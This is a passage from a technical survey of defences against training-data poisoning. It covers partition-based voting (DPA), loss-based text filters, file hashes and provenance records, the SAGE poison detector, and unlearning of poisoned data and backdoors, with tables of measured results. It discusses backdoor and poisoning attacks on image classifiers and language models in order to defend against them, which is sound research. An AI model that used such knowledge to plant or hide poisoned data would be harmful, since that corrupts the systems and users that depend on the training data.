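| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
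| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

A model can learn a good deal from 50 MNIST images, but CIFAR-10 is too hard for that. Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the vote is far less accurate than a standard network trained on all the data, which reaches roughly 95%.

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, DPA often did worse than no defence, even under attack. They used Gradient Canceling with ε = 0.8% on MNIST and 1,200 parts:

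| Model | No defence, clean data | No defence, poisoned data | DPA, clean data | DPA, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% |

DPA lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 3.60 points on clean data, while the attack it was meant to stop lowered it by only 2.77. Voting helped only logistic regression, which was easier to poison and lost little accuracy from having less data. DPA is reasonable for someone who needs a guarantee for individual predictions, but it is a poor way to keep average accuracy high against an attack of this size.

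The voting defense works better when the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi first learned features from all the images without their labels, then trained the voting models on separate sets of labels. With the CIFAR-10 labels split into 1,000 sets, accuracy was 89.02%, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels.

Later work has improved the method without removing the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in a pattern that gives stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n bad ones. If the conjecture is right, DPA is close to the best possible defence when its models learn efficiently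 from little data. The conjecture also suggests that such a guarantee is unlikely for a large language model, which needs most of its training data to work well.

### Text filters and what they discard

Gibberish is the easiest kind of bad text to remove. A filter can score each document with a small language model and discard those with a very high loss. A small GPT-2 has an average loss of about 2.9 on normal web text, while guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Fluent falsehoods pass this filter, as they passed most of the processing in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

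Loss can also be high for unusual but useful text, such as poetry, tables, mathematical notation, dialects and languages that were rare in the filter's own training data.

Suppose that 1% of a million pages are gibberish, and that a filter removes 95% of the gibberish but also 3% of the good pages. It will discard 9,500 bad pages and 29,700 good ones, so about three quarters of the pages it removes are good. That loss may not matter for common kinds of text, but if the filter rejects 500 of only 1,000 good pages in a rare language, the model has half as much text to learn that language from.

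Random noise alone barely raised the loss in Ru and colleagues' experiments, so strict filtering is hard to justify for it. Strict filtering makes more sense against repetitive strings from a small vocabulary, which can make training diverge. But QK-layernorm or a synthetic warm-up can make a model more tolerant of noise without removing any text.

The best evidence for filtering comes from datasets with severe faults, such as the non-English Wikipedias that Tatariya and colleagues cleaned. They used rules for specific faults they had found in the data, which is safer than filtering by a general quality score.

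### File hashes and provenance records

File hashes stop an attacker from replacing images after a dataset's maintainer has checked them, although they also reject harmless changes. But a hash cannot show that the original file was good. The stroke and diabetes data on Kaggle, for example, could have matched their hashes exactly. For such cases a developer needs a provenance record of where each example came from, when it was collected, who labelled it and how software has processed it since.

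Cinà and colleagues recommend similar measures from ordinary computer security. They would let only trusted people change training data and record the changes in an audit trail. They also suggest collecting data at random times and places, which would make it harder for an attacker to time an edit just before a Wikipedia snapshot.

These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem, because the developer can then remove everything from a bad source without identifying each bad example. But a respectable source can still be wrong, like the journal scans that produced "vegetative electron microscopy".

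### SAGE: comparing data with verified examples

A developer who has already found some poisoned data can use it to look for more of the same kind. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

They first train a network on a separate dataset to produce similar features for images of the same class. For each image in the suspect dataset, they measure the similarity sⱼ between its features and those of each verified image j. The estimated probability that the image is poisoned is

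Σ exp(a sⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(a sⱼ),

where gⱼ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for verified clean images, and a determines how much the most similar images count. They remove the image if the result is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose a = 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned image then counts about 49 times as much as each clean one, so the estimate is 2 × 49/(2 × 49 + 20) ≈ 0.83. If the image's similarity to the poisoned images were 0.75, the estimate would be 0.41 and the image would stay.

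When CIFAR-10 contained 500 poisoned images, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and discarded less than 2% of the dataset. After this filtering, three kinds of targeted attack succeeded in at most 5% of trials. A competing method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which drops examples with isolated gradients, discarded about 40% of the images in some tests. On the harder dataset TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but removing them reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

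After cleaning with SAGE, accuracy was up to 5.1 points lower than without a defence. This drop is surprisingly large for a loss of under 2% of the data. Accuracy fell by more than 3.5 points with every defence in the same series of tests, so differences in training may be partly responsible.

Han and colleagues tested the method only on targeted and backdoor attacks, not indiscriminate ones. It might find computed images that resemble each other, but it compares only images, not labels, so it cannot detect a normal photograph with a random wrong label. An attacker could also make the poison images more varied, a possibility that Han and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

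Even 22 examples may be hard to verify. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. Gupta and Passerone propose a detector for automatically collected images that is trained on known attacks. Such a detector avoids manual inspection, but it needs examples of each kind of attack in advance.

### Can a model unlearn poison?

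A developer who discovers poisoned data after training can remove it and train again, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to change the trained weights to what they would have been without the bad data.

One way to do this reverses the calculation that attackers use. At the finished weights, the gradients of the clean and bad examples add up to zero. Removing the bad examples leaves an imbalance, and the change in the weights that corrects it is approximately

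dw = H⁻¹ Σ g_bad,

where H is now the Hessian of the total loss on the clean examples. Suppose a model consists of one number, the average of nine clean values of 0 and one bad value of 10. The average is 1. The bad value's gradient is 1 − 10 = −9, and H = 9, so dw = −1 and the corrected average is 0, as it should be. For a neural network the formula is only an approximation, which gets worse the further the poison has moved the weights.

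Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that existing unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of indiscriminate and targeted poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large amount of computation.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 or 5,000 wrong labels. The developer knew exactly which labels were wrong, but success still varied with the method and the attack. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000.

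Developers seldom know all the bad examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even complete retraining then fails, because the model learns the backdoor again from the poison that remains. Their method starts from a partial list and tries to remove the whole backdoor. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also deals with partly identified poison, using estimates of each example's influence. Neither result shows that a developer could restore accuracy after an indiscriminate attack, which has no single trigger to remove.

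The table compares these defences but leaves out datasets in which every example is altered. In those datasets, filters have no clean data for comparison, and adversarial training is the most reliable defence.

| Defence | Corruption it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing outliers | Accidental outliers, simple poison | Clustered poison at ε = 3% still raised Enron error from 3% to 24% | 5% of the data in that test |
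| Clipping pixel values | Poison with extreme values | Drop for logistic regression fell from 22.79 to 11.28 points at ε = 3% | Almost none |
| Sever | Poison with large gradients in a common direction | Same drop fell from 22.79 to 12.81 points, but only from 63.83 to 59.79 at ε = 10% | Several training runs |
| Noise-tolerant losses | Random wrong labels | Proof for evenly spread noise; no protection if the most common label is wrong | Slower learning from difficult and rare examples |
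| DPA | A limited number of changes of any kind | Half of MNIST test images can withstand 448 changes; half of CIFAR-10's, only 9 | Convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.13% to 95.53% on clean MNIST |
| Text filters | Gibberish, duplicates, wrong languages | Models trained on filtered Wikipedias mostly did as well or better | Rare useful text |
| File hashes | Files that change after collection | Detect any change, but not faults in the original | 62% of the CC3M images still online |
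| Provenance records | Bad sources that someone has identified | No measured effect on accuracy | Record-keeping for every example |
| SAGE | Images similar to known poison | Found at least 480 of 500 targeted poisons; no tests on indiscriminate poison | Expert inspection, up to 5.1 points of accuracy |
| Unlearning | Poison discovered after training | Failed in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues; mixed results since | Some accuracy, but less computation than retraining |
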